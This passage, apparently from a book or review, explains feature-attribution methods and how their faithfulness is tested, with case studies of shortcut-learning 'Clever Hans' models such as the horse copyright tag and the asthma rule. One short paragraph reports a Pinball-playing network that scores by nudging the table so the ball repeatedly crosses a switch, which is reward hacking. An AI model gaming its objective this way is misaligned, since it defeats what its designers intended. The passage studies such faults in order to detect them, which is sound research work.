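Two features can be added in only two orders. The lesion adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The tag adds 0.3 or 0.6, which averages 0.45. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores here, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For an input of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, each number has a Shapley value of one half, since the output stays at zero until both are present. Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The researchers call preferring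 either answer "somewhat subjective".

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP family of methods, which is based on Shapley values. It showed that LIME, relevance propagation and several other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of scores for features that are present or absent. Once "absent" is defined, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

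Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features, which becomes impractical beyond about 20 features. Adding the features in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. The versions of the input with all the features and with none have infinite weight, so the fitted model has to match both outputs exactly. In the example, it must give 0.1 with no features and 0.9 with all of them, and the coefficients are 0.35 and 0.45. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Faster versions exist for particular types of model and use their internal structure.

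The scores for the example, next to what each method requires, are as follows.

| Method | Lesion | Tag | Sum | Access | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | Inputs and outputs | Size of patch, replacement |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | Gradients | Output to explain |
| LIME (weight halves per removal) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Inputs and outputs | Units, distance, width, $K$ |
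| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Gradients | Baseline, number of steps |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Inputs and outputs | Meaning of "absent", number of samples |

All of these numbers are correct. If the hospital stopped printing the tag, the prediction for this patient would fall by 0.6. If the hospital instead wants to divide the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 between the two features, the tag's share is 0.45.

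### Choices that change the answer

The table assumes a baseline with neither feature. Suppose the hospital instead compares the patient's X-ray with a tagged X-ray of a healthy person from the same clinic. The output for that baseline is 0.4, so the change to explain is 0.5. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values now both give 0.5 to the lesion and 0 to the tag. Erasing the tag from the patient's X-ray would still lower the model's output by 0.6, but a reader who didn't know the baseline could conclude that the model ignores the tag.

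Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the product of two features, and they sort attribution methods by five choices of this kind. The user or the designer of the method decides what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which route to take from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to sample, and which rule distributes the output through the network. A list of scores has no definite meaning until these choices are known, and Sarpong and Commey write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Separate tests are needed to check whether the scores reflect what a network does.

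In images, a poor baseline is harder to notice. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline's, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. A black image is a common baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for object recognition. With that baseline, a black mark on an X-ray scores zero however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

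The meaning of "absent" causes more problems when features occur together, as shortcuts and real signs of disease do. Suppose half of a clinic's X-rays show both the lesion and the tag, and the other half show neither. A model ignores the lesion and outputs $0.1 + 0.8T$, where $T$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.5, and its output for a patient with both features is 0.9, leaving a difference of 0.4 to divide between the two features.

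One way to treat a feature as absent is to replace its value with values from other X-rays, regardless of the remaining features. The lesion then scores 0 and the tag 0.4, which matches how the model works. The other way is to average the output over X-rays that match the features still present. Since every X-ray with a lesion also has a tag, knowing only that a lesion is present raises the expected output to 0.9. Both features then score 0.2, so the lesion gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

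Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but several of the approximations they describe assume that features are independent and so amount to the first. Sarpong and Commey review the dispute over which is better. Critics of the first way object that it runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a lesion without a tag, where the model's behaviour may mean little. This objection is weaker for the hospital, because another hospital would send X-rays that show a lesion and no tag.

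An explanation also depends on the unit chosen for scoring. Scores for a whole tag, for a patch containing the tag and part of the shoulder, and for each of a hundred pixels are not comparable. Some features do not fit into any such unit. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the prediction.

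### Testing for a concept

Someone who suspects that the tint influences a prediction could collect sepia photographs of many different subjects and test whether the model responds to the tint they share. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

The user supplies examples of the concept and a set of random images for comparison. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. The user then chooses a layer of the network, and the method runs all the images through the network and records the responses of the neurons in that layer. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear classifier then separates the concept images from the random ones with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to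 this boundary, $v$, represents the concept.

The next step is to see whether moving in that direction raises the output for a class, such as "retro". If $a(x)$ stands for the layer's responses to image $x$, and $h$ for the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for the class, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a slight push towards the concept would raise the class score for 90% of those images. The TCAV score uses only the sign of $S(x)$, so it doesn't measure how much the class score would rise.

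Any set of images produces some direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and discard a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they found that the colour red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and the concept "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. The last association would hold in most photographs of dogsleds but not all.

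Concept tests require access to the network's internal responses and gradients, but no retraining. The result describes a whole class of images, so users don't have to generalise from individual maps. The examples need to be chosen carefully. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits and ties. If a hospital took its examples of the tag from one clinic, the direction could just as easily represent that clinic's X-ray machine. Users also have to think of the concept first, which is not necessary with methods that search a network's interior for features nobody has named.

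### Tracing a prediction to training examples

A model can only have learned to use the tag from its training data, so another approach is to ask which training images most influenced a prediction. The obvious way to measure an image's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs, but doing this for thousands of images would be far too expensive. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to deep networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If $\ell$ is the error on an example and $\theta$ the weights, removing training example $z$ from a set of $N$ changes the error on a test example $z_*$ by approximately

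$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

The gradients here are with respect to the weights, not the pixels. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, with one row and one column for every weight. For a network with ten million weights, $H$ has a hundred trillion entries, so practical versions of the method have to approximate it.

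*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients as its score, which omits the matrix and takes less computation. If the gradients point in similar directions, a small change of weights that reduces the error on the training example also reduces it on the test example, so the training example supports the correct label. A negative score means the training example pushes the model away from that label, which can happen when the model represents two images similarly but they have different labels.

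Either method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. The user must choose how to measure influence and needs the model's weights, training images and labels, which an outside hospital is unlikely to have for a commercial product. If the ten highest-ranked images all have a tag in the corner, an engineer has good reason to suspect that the model relied on the tag. But the images may share other properties, and the engineer cannot tell from the ranking which one mattered.

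Bacha and George therefore combine the two kinds of attribution. They calculate how the influence of a training image would change if each of its pixels changed slightly, which gives a map of the regions that made the image influential. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlights the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when it is labelled "dog". To check the maps, they mask parts of the training images and retrain the network.

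## Faulty models that inspection exposed

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions across Germany. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered correctly 50 times out of 56 when he could see the questioner, but only 2 times out of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was responding to movements that Pfungst noticed in the questioners, who unconsciously tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last tap.

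Machine learning researchers call a model a Clever Hans if it gets the right answers by using a shortcut. The horse Hans also answered correctly, and nobody was cheating. More exhibitions of the same kind would not have exposed his shortcut, because he could always see a questioner who knew the answer. Testing a model on held-out data has the same weakness if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Pfungst discovered the cue Hans relied on by removing it, and the best-supported cases in machine learning include a similar test.

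### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier to see whether people would notice the fault. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

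The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which showed the image patches that led to each label, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

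| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues describe no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some of the change may come from the second look, or from the first round of questions, which prompted the students to think about what separated the two kinds of photograph. These effects seem unlikely to account for all 13 additional students who mentioned snow, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise they explain. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because 17 students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation. The experiment also included no reliable classifier, so it doesn't show whether explanations lower trust only in unreliable ones.

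There is some evidence that looking at examples without explanations is not enough to expose a faulty model. In the newsgroup data, message headers unintentionally revealed the topic. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants examined many of a classifier's mistakes on these data without noticing the problem. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with the same weakness.

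### The tag on the horse pictures

Another unplanned shortcut was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) tested a deep network on it alongside a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as statistics and passes these to a linear classifier. The measure was average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that do not. Over all 20 kinds of object, the network averaged 72.1 per cent and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0. For horses they were almost level, at 81.6 and 80.5.

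The researchers then used relevance propagation to make heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the tag by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

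These edits show that the tag can decide the label. But it cannot account for the whole score, because about four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. Many of those come from riding competitions, where the classifier relied heavily on the hurdles. Similarly, it recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Bach and colleagues recommend checking heatmaps while collecting data and choosing models, so that developers can pick a different model or add pictures that break the link between the tag and the horse.

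Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search for such faults with a procedure called Spectral Relevance Analysis. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones into clusters. A statistic from the clustering indicates how many clearly separate clusters there are, and a person then inspects those clusters instead of every heatmap. For the horse pictures, the procedure produced four clusters. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

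The clustering also exposed a fault in the deep network, which until then had seemed sound, unlike the other model. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Aeroplanes were its second-best class, with an average precision of 88.1 per cent, so the score did not reveal the fault. The researchers had also missed it earlier, when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

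Lapuschkin and colleagues also found odd behaviour that was not clearly a fault. One network played the Atari game *Pinball* better than people do, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. Recorded games showed that the network earned points by nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch forever. This scores well in that version of the game, but a real pinball machine would soon register a tilt.

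### The asthma rule

Inspecting a model does not always require an attribution method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

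The project also tried a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the pattern in the data was real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home patients whose survival depended on intensive care.

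Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed this fault, because they had received the same care. Data from a second hospital might not have revealed it either, if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The pattern would have stopped holding only when hospitals began to act on the model's predictions. By contrast, any new set of horse pictures without tags could have exposed the model's reliance on the tag.

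The team inferred from the rule-based system that the neural networks relied on asthma, but nobody demonstrated it. The inference is plausible because logistic regression had learned the same pattern. The team could have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma feature, but rejected them because they might have contained other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned a similar pattern about them. The team instead chose logistic regression, whose weight for asthma it could correct by hand.

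Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate curves for single features and small maps for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each one. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of random forests. The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. They would delete or redraw these curves if further investigation confirmed it.

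Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and notes that the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Although that system was readable and had exposed the asthma pattern, it did not reveal similar patterns in the same data. Caruana believes that the neural networks had learned these patterns too, but this again is an inference. He also points out that the patterns are not faults for every purpose, since they would improve an insurance company's forecasts of deaths under current treatment.

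### Faults in models that others build on

The horse and pneumonia models learned from examples with known answers, called labels. In unsupervised learning, a model learns from data without labels. The model converts each image into a set of numbers, called its representation, and developers often train a small classifier on these numbers. A fault in the representation can then affect every classifier built on it.

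In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues recreated the situation early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when chest X-rays of infected patients were scarce. They combined 342 X-rays of COVID patients and 193 of other patients from a public GitHub collection with 2,597 older X-rays without COVID from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They processed the images with PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on medical images and their captions, and trained a classifier on its output.

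The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It labelled every NIH image correctly but reported COVID in 40 per cent of the uninfected patients from the GitHub collection. The test set had only 25 of these patients, so that percentage represents about ten mistakes. Kauffmann and colleagues then used a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both images.

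Reliance on text would explain the false alarms, since infected and uninfected patients in the GitHub collection could have similar annotations. But the scores alone do not prove that the classifier relied on text. All the COVID images came from GitHub, so any visible difference between the two collections, such as one caused by different X-ray machines, would have helped the classifier with the NIH images but not helped it tell infected from uninfected patients within the GitHub collection.

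Kauffmann and colleagues provide stronger evidence for everyday photographs, because they changed the suspected feature. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because both pictures had a logo in the corner. When the researchers added a logo to every truck picture, which made it useless as a clue, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell. Accuracy hardly changed for classifiers built on two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, but those models' representations of fish pictures responded to the people in them and not to the fish.

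The last experiments tested anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of intact factory products and flag items that differ. A simple detector called D2Neighbors measures how far a picture's pixels are from those of similar training pictures. Its heatmaps mostly covered the real defects, but part of the score came from fine detail in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, which removes such detail. Image quality improved, but the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

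The table gives accuracy for the photographs and the F1 score for the detectors. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model and task | Change in the pictures | Before | After | After, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish | Only pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% | not reported |
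| Barlow Twins, fish | Only pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% | not reported |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Smoother shrinking | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore (a more advanced detector), defects | Smoother shrinking | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The researchers based their repairs on the explanations, removing the internal components of CLIP that responded most strongly to text and blurring the input to the detectors. Both repairs restored performance, which is good evidence that the explanations had identified a real cause. The fish results are less clear, because an ordinary supervised classifier also lost two points on the pictures with people, which suggests that these pictures are somewhat harder for any model.

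Kauffmann and colleagues present their work as the first to show that such faults are widespread in unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already compared explanations with maps of the actual defects and reported such faults in every anomaly detector it examined. It also found that combining several faulty detectors reduced the effect, presumably because their faults differed.

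### How often inspection misses a fault

These cases cannot show how often inspection succeeds, because researchers rarely publish inspections that find nothing. If 100 models relied on hidden shortcuts, a method that exposed 90 of them and a method that exposed ten would both supply enough striking examples for several papers. The two misses described here, the aeroplane padding and the chest pain pattern, are known only because the researchers later examined the same data with a better tool.

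The published faults may also be easier to find than most. Snow, a copyright tag and printed text are all visible, confined to one part of the picture and plainly irrelevant to the question. The cases are also not fully independent. Montavon, Samek and Müller co-wrote the three papers led by Bach, Lapuschkin and Kauffmann, and they helped develop relevance propagation, the method used in all three.

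False alarms are just as hard to count. A developer who discards a model because of a suspicious heatmap usually never learns whether it would have worked. To measure either kind of error, researchers need both faulty and sound models, and inspectors who do not know which is which. The husky experiment came close to this design, but it had only one model, and nearly half the students had guessed its fault before they saw an explanation.

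## Whether an explanation reports what the model does

An inspection can also miss a fault because the explanation is wrong. Suppose a hospital's engineers make heatmaps for their X-ray model, and the lungs light up while the printed tag stays dark. The model may be sound, or it may rely on the tag and the heatmap method failed to detect this. The heatmaps would look the same either way, so the engineers can rely on them only if the method is faithful, meaning that its scores match what the model does.

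Nobody knows an opaque model's true reasons, so nobody can check the heatmaps against them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features mattered to the model would not need to estimate them. Grote and colleagues call this a second-order problem, because people who use an explanation method to judge a model must also judge whether the method is reliable. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that people can verify an explanation only through other proxies, which raise the same problem.

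Interventions partly solve this problem because they test the model directly. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the copyright tag from a horse picture, the classifier's output confirmed that it had relied on the tag, as the heatmap indicated. But such a check covers only one feature, which someone must already suspect. Researchers have to test indirectly whether an explanation method is faithful in general.

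Asking an expert whether a heatmap looks sensible tests its plausibility, or how well it agrees with human judgement. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what the model does. If the model relies on a tag in the image but the heatmap highlights the lesion, a radiologist will approve of the heatmap even though it is wrong.

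### Models whose features are known

One solution is to test the method on a readable model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, to sort reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative. They limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. LIME then picked up to ten words for each review in the test set. On average, its explanations contained more than 90 per cent of the words the classifier had used, for both classifiers and both kinds of review. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

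This score, called recall, doesn't penalise an explanation for wrong weights, or for extra words when the classifier used fewer than ten. The logistic regression also suited LIME, since both use a weighted sum of words. The decision trees were a fairer test, but a tree that uses ten words is still far simpler than a deep network.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test on models too complex for people to read, including random forests of 1,000 trees. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and removed them from each review. If the prediction changed, they knew without any explanation method that it had depended on those words. They then checked whether a simulated user could tell from the explanation alone if a prediction depended on them. LIME beat the three alternatives on every model. However, the test favors LIME, because LIME also builds its explanations by deleting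 words.

Researchers can also test an explanation method by planting a feature. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who insert known words into the training texts as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and then check whether the method ranks them near the top. The researchers then know one of the model's actual reasons but not the others, so a method could pass while scoring every other word wrongly.

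### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement, that an explanation that reports what a model does should change when the model changes. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new heatmaps with the original ones. In the second, they trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels. The second network could only memorise its training images, so it did no better than guessing on new ones.

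Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the last layer that retains positions in the image. Guided backpropagation failed, because its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. This method computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data, and the two look strikingly alike. A radiologist who saw a lesion outlined in a heatmap could easily mistake the outline for evidence that the model had recognised the lesion.

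Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In the heatmap for one photograph, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the bird appears even when the gradients are random. An engineer who looked at the shapes in the heatmap could not have told the trained network from the randomised one. The signs of the scores, however, were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original signed scores fell to zero. Only the signed scores passed both tests, although Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as having passed them.

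Passing these tests is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A method that converted the weights into random noise would pass, because changing the weights would change the noise.

A failed sanity check may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. It tested methods on composite images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this modified test. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps for trained networks looked different from those for a random network. A likely explanation for the earlier failures is that a picture of a single object leaves a method little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. A pass or a failure therefore applies to a method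 on a particular network and dataset, so a hospital cannot assume that results from bird photographs hold for X-rays.

### Deleting features and retraining

If an explanation is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should reduce the model's accuracy more than deleting others. Researchers often test this by greying out the top-ranked pixels and running the model again. As with occlusion, however, the training images had no such grey areas, so the greying may cause part of the fall in accuracy.

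Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ResNet-50, a common image network that labelled 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information. Most of the original network's fall in accuracy therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar.

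Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore includes retraining:

1. An attribution method scores every pixel in every training and test image.
2. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, at levels from 10 to 90 per cent.
3. They train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method's score.

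For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter. On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level. Two other methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. Both compute scores for 15 noisy copies of the image. VarGrad then takes the variance of those scores, while SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation tests, so a method can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

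Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is not the network that the heatmaps explain. This matters when features are redundant, as a shortcut and a real sign of disease often are. Suppose a model relies on the lesion and is right for 90 per cent of X-rays, at a hospital where the tag matches the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time. A correct explanation ranks the lesion first, but if the engineers erase the lesions and retrain, the new model learns to use the tag and scores 95 per cent. If they instead follow a wrong explanation that ranks the tag first, and erase the tags, the retrained model uses the lesion and scores 90 per cent. ROAR treats lower accuracy after retraining as the sign of a better explanation, so it rates the wrong explanation above the correct one. Deleting more pixels would not help, because once both features are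 gone the two rankings have removed the same information.

ROAR thus measures how much the deleted pixels reveal about the label, which can differ from how much the model used them. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) used this difference to test ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurring finished heatmaps without using the model or the image. Such blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, sometimes only slightly. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's confounding factors.

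This is probably because a blurred heatmap removes solid patches instead of scattered pixels, whose neighbours would have contained much the same information. Song and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pixels to delete that don't depend on the model. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when a random half of the pixels was deleted, and 28 per cent when a single random rectangle of the same total area was deleted. This may partly explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

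### When explanations disagree

Engineers who cannot check an explanation method against the truth often run several methods and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that explanations of the same prediction conflicted. Nearly all of them accepted that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They considered explanations to be in conflict when the top features were different, the features were in a different order or their scores had opposite signs.

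Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four compare the $k$ highest-ranked features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. If one method's top three features are tag, lesion, age and another's are lesion, tag, age, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is one third. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features the user selects, using the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

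They applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. The amount of conflict varied widely:

- For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- For a network that predicts COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists share at least three.
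- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same super-pixels. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. In about a third of the answers, participants cited a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they cited intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

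Judging explanations by intuition is especially risky for someone checking whether a model uses shortcuts. If the model bases its prediction on a printed tag, the faithful explanation will look odd, and a person who prefers a more sensible-looking one will discard the evidence of the fault.

Still, two conflicting explanations may both be correct. In the earlier example of a lesion and a tag, the tag's scores of 0.6 and 0.45 measured different things. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and the meaning of "absent". If two programs estimate the same Shapley values with the same choices and get clearly different results, at least one of them is wrong.

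Agreement between methods is weak evidence when they share a defect. When Krishna and colleagues tested models for tabular data, Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. With a baseline of zeros, that method amounts to Integrated Gradients with a single step. Both would therefore give a score of zero to a feature that matches the baseline, such as a black mark on an X-ray, even if the model relied on it. Someone comparing the two could then take their agreement as confirmation that the mark didn't matter.

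Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree about the finished model. Such a model may really be easier to explain, but this agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are faithful. Grote and colleagues note that people can also deliberately manipulate explanations. This matters most when whoever supplies the explanation stands to gain from the model's approval.

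### Faithfulness measures as of 2026

The measures of faithfulness involve choices of their own. One that Sarpong and Commey describe as standard is infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced. It uses an explanation's scores $\phi$ to predict how much the output will fall after a change $I$ to the input, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

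Lower values are better. For the X-ray with a lesion and a tag, two of the earlier methods make the following predictions.

| Feature removed | Actual fall | Predicted by removing one feature at a time | Predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Lesion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

Two evaluators can both measure infidelity correctly and still rank the methods differently, depending on which features they remove. Removing only single features gives the first method a perfect score of 0 and Integrated Gradients a score of 0.0225. Removing both features together gives Integrated Gradients the perfect score and the first method 0.09.

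The same problem occurs on a larger scale. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that a method that ranks first on one popular measure often ranks last on another. ERASER, a benchmark for language tasks, compares explanations with words that people marked as evidence. Methods that do well on other measures often fail to find these words. The methods could be at fault, or the models may have relied on other words, and the comparison doesn't show which.

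Sarpong and Commey therefore hold that researchers should not treat any single measure as authoritative, but should use several and report where they conflict. Their 2026 survey mainly covers research up to the end of 2024, but newer work supports the same conclusion. Song and colleagues, who presented the current version of their blurring experiments at a 2026 workshop, describe ROAR as still widely used. A hospital can look up a classifier's accuracy on a public dataset, but it has no comparable figure for how faithful a heatmap method is.

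### Severe tests and idealisations

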